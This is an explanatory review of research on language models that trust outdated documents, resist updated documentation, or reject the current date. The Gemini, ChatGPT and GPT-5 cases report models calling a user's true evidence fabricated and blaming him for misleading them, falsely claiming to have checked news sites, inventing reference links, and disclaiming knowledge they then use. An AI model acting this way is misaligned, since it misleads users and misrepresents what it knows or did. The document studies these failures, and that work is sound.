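| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were not more resistant to outdated documents, and in medicine they did worse. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document, depending on the field, yet adding one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The share was much smaller in other fields, with 12 of 46 correct answers overturned in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so its medical result can't be compared directly with the neutral or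 instructed results.

When given current documents and told to follow them, six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. They corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without the documents. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use documents but can't tell which ones are still trustworthy. However, a model that simply obeyed the instruction would follow every document, old or new, even if it could tell them apart.

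These figures also give a rough idea of when a search system is worth having. Llama-3.1-8B answered 56 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself, 86 with current documents and about 19 with outdated ones. If a share *p* of the documents is current, it should get 19 + 67*p* right, which is more than 56 only if *p* is above 55%. For Llama-3.1-70B, which knew more to begin with and lost more, the threshold is 72%. (This assumes that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer.)

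A model may still use a document that it identifies as possibly out of date. In a separate test that supplied the dates of both the document and the question, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of 87 current documents as current but only 10 of 87 outdated ones. It labelled 76 of the outdated ones "uncertain". When instructed to follow the document, it answered incorrectly on 36 of the 49 questions where it had used this label. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the current ones.

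### The same document on two dates

An outdated document and a current one recommend different things, so a model might reject one for reasons unrelated to its age. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a documented end date and changed only the supposed date of the question, keeping the old document, the question and the two answer options the same. In the aspirin example, the 2016 advice would be right for a question dated 2019 and wrong for one dated 2024.

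They measured how much the model's use of the old answer changed between the two dates:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice is valid − share of old answers after it has lapsed

A perfect model scores 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores 0, whether it always gives the old answer or always the new one. Two other versions of the prompt also stated when the advice had lapsed, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

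| Model | Dates only | Lapse date in a sentence | Lapse date in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated the lapse date, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

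The versions with a lapse date are much easier. With dates alone, the model has to have learned that the task force changed its advice in April 2022. Once the prompt supplies that date, the model only has to check whether 2024 comes after 2022. The large models can therefore apply a lapse date they are given, but the experiment doesn't show whether they fail with dates alone because they don't recall the lapse date or because they don't use it. In practice, somebody has to supply the date, because nobody writing a guideline in 2016 could know that it would lapse in 2022.

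### What patching the date shows

Ahmed and colleagues then used activation patching on up to 20 reversals for each large model, cases where the model preferred the old answer on the earlier date and the new one on the later date. They copied the internal state at the question's date from the prompt where the advice was valid into the prompt where it had lapsed. This moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Copying the state around the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the preference by no more than 0.04 logits.

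The large numbers are less informative than they look. The researchers copied the state at the first layer, where it contains little besides the date, and the prompts differed only in the date. The intervention was therefore almost the same as retyping the date, which changes the preference by 23.07 and 7.78 logits.

The date began to affect the answer at the last position of the prompt from about layer 31 in Llama and layer 55 in Qwen, and its effect reached 75% to 80% of full strength about eight layers later. Attention heads made the main early contribution. The researchers selected the 25 most influential heads on ten reversals and confirmed 15 of them on ten others. The same heads helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. In layer 39 of Llama, they carried 39% of the effect in the guideline task, 36% in date comparison and 35% in the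 threshold task. The models seem to use a general mechanism for comparing quantities, which would explain why they do so well once they have two dates to compare.

### Ranking newer documents higher

A search system could instead remove old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple rule on a collection with one current and two outdated documents per question:

score = 0.5 · similarity to the question + 0.5 · recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that it replaces or has been replaced by other advice

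Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. When the dates were correct, the rule lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. GPT-4o's rate in medicine fell from 62% to 53%. Even with the rule, more than half of the answers that had been right without a document went wrong in all four comparisons.

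The formula may partly explain the small gain. If a collection covers 1990 to 2025, a document from 2022 scores only 0.5 × 6/35, or about 0.09, higher on recency than one from 2016, so an old page whose wording is somewhat closer to the question can still rank first. The rule made little difference when dates were missing, and it never selected the current document when dates were wrong. Even accurate publication dates can mislead, since an old guideline may still be in force and a new page may repeat outdated advice.

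### Documentation newer than the model

In software, the document is often right and the model is out of date. A programmer might tell a coding assistant that the latest version of a library has removed a function that appears often in the code the model was trained on.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this with invented changes to Python and three Llama 3 models. They first had each model solve a programming problem, then picked a function or operator from its solution and announced in the prompt that it had been removed. Some prompts attributed the change to the most recent version of Python, and others described an imaginary language that was otherwise like Python. In a third kind of change, the old function had an identical replacement whose name began with "new_". The table shows how often the models kept to the old interface:

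| Announced change | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function removed | 95% | 84% | 83% |
| Function replaced by a renamed copy | 83% | 76% | 52% |
| Operator removed | 95% | 92% | 89% |

In another 14% of its answers to the second kind of change, the largest model used both the old function and the new one, and none of those programs worked. Some of the models' resistance is understandable, because Python's developers are unlikely to remove an operator such as the plus sign. But the models also kept using old functions when they only had to use a new name.

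When the prompt named a replacement, the largest model complied more often (26% of answers, up from 17%), and the share of its answers that both complied and worked stayed at 14%. Only the two smaller models produced fewer programs that did both. Bae and colleagues suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, since a smaller share of the complying programs were correct. This is misleading for the largest model, where that share fell only because more answers complied.

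Model size also had opposite effects in the two parts of the study. When a prompt gave the wrong capital for a country, the smallest model repeated it 48% of the time and the largest less than 1%. In programming, the largest model was the most likely to follow the prompt. It probably knew more of the capitals, but it was also better at carrying out unusual instructions in code.

Real documentation works better. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, nearly all made after the models' training data ends. With only a short description of the change, the models made some attempt to use the new interface in 75% of their programs, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. These results differ from those of Bae and colleagues partly because the prompts here asked for a demonstration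 of the new interface, whereas Bae and colleagues posed a problem that the old function could solve.

Even when given the documentation, the models could still fall back on older code. NumPy, a library for numerical work, added a function called `unique_values` in 2024. When GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate it, the model called the older function `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. Functions with changed parameters were the hardest, and only 58% of the programs that attempted to use them ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of all programs that ran from 66% to 74%, mostly because of the check. Nearly half of the remaining crashes were unrelated to the update, so they are not evidence of a conflict with pretrained knowledge. The researchers also had to use old models because they needed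 ones trained before December 2023.

### Detecting the conflict and steering the model

Bae and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream to detect conflicts. On the programming prompts, the probes were nearly perfect from the early layers onward. But they may have learned to recognise the wording, because half the prompts contained a conflicting statement and the other half did not.

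A harder test is whether a probe trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners can detect a conflict in programming. In the 8-billion-weight model, its accuracy reached 80.65% at layer 20, the figure in the paper's abstract, but was 63% one layer earlier and 50%, the level of guessing, two layers later. Accuracy was also close to 50% in most other layers of all three models, and it was 28% in one layer of the 3-billion-weight model. These results are weak evidence for a general internal signal of conflict.

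To steer the model, the researchers took the average difference between activations on conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept only the part along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream. They then counted how many answers switched to the intended source. Steering towards the announced change, which is what a programmer with new documentation would want, succeeded in only 6% to 24% of cases on the two sets of programming problems. With the probe trained on factual questions, it succeeded in 9% of cases in the largest model, or 12.6% counting both steering directions. The abstract describes that 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results table it is the success rate itself.

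Ahmed and colleagues also had little success steering Qwen2.5-7B away from outdated advice. Their best setting corrected 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than steering in random directions. Minder and colleagues trained a direction for this purpose that worked far more reliably, but on short factual answers.

### When the documents contradict each other

A search often returns old and new pages together. Ouyang, Pan and Cheng (2025) found in *HoH* that outdated information lowered accuracy and could mislead models even when the current information was available.

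A model sometimes has to work out what period a document covers as well as which document is newest. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which university a researcher was at in 2030. One document places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The other, dated December 2038, reports that he has completed 14 years at Macquarie University. The model has to work out that he arrived in about 2024, so the answer is Macquarie. On 960 conflicts that depend on time, GPT-5 got 68% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 19.5%.

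The order of the documents matters too. In a separate set of tasks, every document was valid and the model had to write a balanced summary. Yang and colleagues estimated each document's contribution by measuring how much more likely the summary became when they added that document, averaged over all combinations of the others. All seven models relied too heavily on the first document. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first document accounted for 69% of the total when the documents described different people with the same name, compared with about a third under an equal split. It accounted for 38% when the documents differed in detail and 35% when they differed in viewpoint, where equal shares would have been around 20%.

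After the researchers shuffled the documents, whichever came first still dominated, so the content of particular documents can't explain the effect. But in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, Llama-2-7B gave more weight to the last passage.

Yang and colleagues reduced the imbalance by averaging the model's internal states from reading each document alone, then steering the model towards that average. The same method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the time-dependent questions from 19.5% to 38.7%, but GPT-OSS-20B, which already scored 63.2%, gained less than one percentage point.

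## Models that reject today's date and recent events

A model can reject a true date outright, unlike the models in the experiment with lapsed guidelines, which accepted the date of a question but often failed to use it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and told it that the year was 2025, but Gemini insisted that it was 2024. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model called his evidence fabricated, and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that it accused him of trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that the model accepted the date and apologised once web search, which had been off, was turned on.

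Karpathy's evidence and the search results both reached the model as text in its context, but they came from different sources. A user can forge an article, so some suspicion of pasted evidence is reasonable. Karpathy's claim was still plausible, because a model's weights hold information about roughly when its training data end but not about today's date, and developers release a model months after that cutoff. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's model card (a developer's overview) for a later model, says the Gemini 3 family's knowledge ends in January 2025. The finished Gemini 3 therefore never ran in 2024, and its knowledge was already about ten months out of date on release day.

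Users had complained about the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote that Gemini 2 models treated anything newer than their training data as a typo or a mistake. In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user uploaded four web pages about events of early 2025. The model described the pages as consistent with 31 March 2025, the timeframe "you stated you are experiencing", but still gave the real date as 20 June 2024. It claimed to have confirmed this with several news sites. Live news sites would have shown a later date, so the model either read old copies or checked nothing.

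### Right answers about a "hypothetical" present

Search did not fully solve the problem. Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives four examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro read current search results and treated them as fiction. When Kaufman asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. When he asked about the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 as made up, although he was using it at work.

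Putting the date in the prompt didn't help either. The prompt for a question about the vice president gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and Gemini treated this as further evidence that someone was testing it.

Kaufman writes that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer but uses extra time and tokens to do so. Judged only by its answers, Gemini would appear to follow its context here, but its reasoning suggests that it follows the context as if it were fiction. This matters when the answer depends on whether the news is real. For example, when asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini interpreted the question as a request for a forecast written as if it were news, and its reasoning included a plan to fill out the answer with scheduled events.

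One reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guessed that the suspicion was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take control of a model. Another suggested that Google teach the model to expect its knowledge to be months out of date.

Without search, the same assumption can do more harm. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a Gemini coding agent that offered to add references about a war to a website. All the links were invented, and the agent gave the explanation that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini web app gave the user several good, current links. The user suspected that Google had trained the two differently, but the web app may just have searched.

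### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Gemini had doubted documents in its context, whereas ChatGPT was given only a question that assumed the capture had happened.

The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had training data up to September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Those data could show only that nobody had captured Maduro by then, so ChatGPT's denial of the capture relied on nothing having changed in more than a year. Its answer also attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, as Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT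 can't be trusted with breaking news*. The search service Perplexity made the same mistake, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

*Wired* called such answers expected behaviour for a model with a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. The Tow Center disagreed. On 5 January, it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the first answer was wrong because the system had not searched. Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots use automated routing to decide which questions need it, and companies don't disclose how the routing works. A spokesperson for Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

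One correct answer doesn't show how often the routing fails, and after two days of news coverage the question may have been easier to recognise as news. But the Tow Center is right that the cutoff alone can't explain the denial. Even without a search, the model could have replied that its information ended in 2024. The Tow Center argues that when a company advertises live search, failing to use it on an obvious news question is a product defect, and that users shouldn't have to guess when the model hasn't searched.

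### Swapping responses between two training pipelines

A developer could try to stop a model from rejecting today's date by deleting the training examples that show this behavior. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigated why this works so poorly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to imitate a set of responses, often written by another model, called the teacher. The same team's earlier paper, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

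To measure disbelief, the team used 800 prompts, each with a request to summarize a document dated 2026. A second model judged whether the response, or the reasoning before it, expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that did.

The team compared two training pipelines, one for Gemini 3 Flash, which doubts the date, and one for the open model Olmo 3, which does not. The method resembles activation patching, except that it swaps training responses between pipelines instead of internal states between prompts:

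1. Take 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and train the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them, using Olmo's original responses, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The disbelief did not persist, so pretraining had not made it inevitable.
2. Keep the prompts but use responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Now the disbelief persisted. Since only the responses had changed, they must have caused the difference.
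3. Repeat this with two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Students of teachers that doubted the date more also tended to doubt it more, though always less than their teachers did.
4. Choose at random, for each prompt, between the Gemini response and the Olmo response. Disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses.
5. Pick out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date, and treat them separately from the rest.

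The last step gave the most surprising result:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From Gemini | From Olmo | Present |
| From Olmo | From Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | From Gemini | Little different from using Gemini's responses throughout |
| None, prompts deleted | From Olmo | Little different from using Olmo's responses throughout |

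Gemini's responses to 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the behaviour, and Olmo's responses to the same 7% were enough to prevent it, yet deleting those prompts barely reduced it. The training data in the second row includes hundreds of examples that treat dates normally, while the third row has none, so the model can only generalise from the other Gemini responses. Google DeepMind could not determine what it learns from them. It may infer a whole character, including the doubt about dates, or it may generalise from milder signs of doubt that the filter missed. In either case, replacing bad examples with good ones works better than deleting them.

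The team also ruled out subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through unrelated data. This requires both models to start from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The doubt also doesn't seem to be just part of a general suspicion of being in a simulation. For 2,327 of the prompts, one of the responses mentioned that possibility, but swapping the responses to these prompts affected date disbelief no more than expected for that number of prompts.

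The study explains how the trait passes from teacher to student but not how the teacher acquired it. The trait could have come from Gemini 2.5 if each generation of Gemini helps write the next one's training responses, but the experiments didn't test this. They also used Olmo's prompts, so the results could differ with the prompts Google uses for training. The trait may not be unique to Gemini, either. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post reports a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B did.

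### Two senses of the current year

Many services put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested how far this changes a model's sense of time. They measured the current year in two ways. The declared year is the one a model gives when asked. The verb-tense year comes from how the model continues phrases such as "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there". It is the first year *y* for which

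P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there")

In 13 models without post-training, the verb-tense year was on average only 0.85 years from the end of the training data, so pretraining alone encodes that date fairly accurately. A reliable declared year develops only during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the small model OLMo2-1B's answers to ten differently worded prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, its answer was always 2023. Adding 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data changed the declared year to 2223, while the verb-tense year stayed at 2022. This agrees with the DeepMind result that fine-tuning responses largely determine a model's answers about the date.

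Van Adrichem and colleagues then wrote "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by one of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The table shows how often each measure matched the stated year exactly:

| Model | Declared year | Verb-tense year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
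| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

An exact match is a strict standard, and few people need a model to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. But the prompt barely changed the verb-tense year in OLMo2-1B, which stayed between 2019 and 2030. Editing the weights didn't make the two measures agree either. One edit moved the verb-tense year to within six years of the target but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023.

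The verb tense and the declared year also seem to depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers could change the tense by replacing a single direction in the residual stream at the year's last token, at any layer from 4 to 22. They found no consistent location for changing the declared year.

These results make it less surprising that Gemini could read today's date in its prompt and still reason as if the present were hypothetical. They don't prove that the cause is the same, because the study didn't test Gemini, and it measured verb tense rather than belief. In ordinary use, the stated date is also only a year or two after the training cutoff, a much smaller shift than most in the experiment.

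### What models know and what they claim to know

When a model has no record of an event, either the event never happened or it happened after the training data end. To judge which is more likely, the model needs some idea of when its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version, the model chose among three or four answers. In another, each answer appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.

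The knowledge test left out figures that a model could get right just by repeating the previous month's value. It kept all the interest-rate decisions, although rates stayed the same in 78% of months. Rises, cuts and no change had equal weight, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would score only a third on these decisions. Guessing would score about 27% on the resulting 1,340 facts.

| Model | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Correct on facts it claimed not to know |
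| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

The second column covers all 2,226 facts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the first. GPT-5's denials are also less contradictory than they look, because picking the right share price from four options is easier than recalling it, and a model that is 60% sure of an answer may reasonably say that it doesn't know. GPT-5's gap was widest on share prices, where it got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%. Qwen3-8B has the more serious problem, because it claimed to know most of the facts but did little better than guessing.

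Qian and colleagues also compared the date when each model's knowledge ended with the date when it stopped claiming to know things. For GPT-5, both dates fell in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its official cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know about the period up to early 2023, and its official cutoff is December 2023. An official cutoff describes the training data, and a model may retain little from the few years before it.

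GPT-5 almost always said that it did not know when asked about facts from after its knowledge ended. The version of ChatGPT that denied Maduro's capture had the same official cutoff, so a model of that generation can recognise the limit when a question gives a date and offers "I do not know" as an answer. In an ordinary chat, it has to consider without prompting that it may not know.

The researchers also tried the reverse of Karpathy's conversation by giving the models a past date. Financial researchers do this to test a model's forecasting on events that have already happened. With a past date in the prompt, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When the prompt gave the date as 31 December 2020, GPT-5's answer disclaimed any knowledge of Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 and then "predicted"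 the exact figure, $55.51. The date changed how the model described its answer but did not remove the knowledge behind it. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy stayed the same, but the share of its answers that claimed prior knowledge rose from 37% to 46%.

### Newer models

Training a model on more recent data brings its knowledge closer to the present but can leave that knowledge uneven. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash dated 2 September 2026. The card gives March 2026 as the model's cutoff but says its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. Such a model may know about an event from early 2026 but not one from 2025, so it can't conclude that the 2025 event never happened just because it doesn't know about it.

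In *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*, a user complains that another recent model was reluctant to search for new products, even though its instructions gave the current date and its cutoff. This is weak evidence, since most of the complaint is the model's analysis of its own behaviour, written at the user's request. The complaint also concerns a failure to search, as in the Maduro case, rather than a refusal to accept the date.

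It is not yet known whether Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 still reject today's date. DeepMind's 800 prompts would need newer documents to test this fairly, because a model with training data up to March 2026 is unlikely to reject a document from January of that year.
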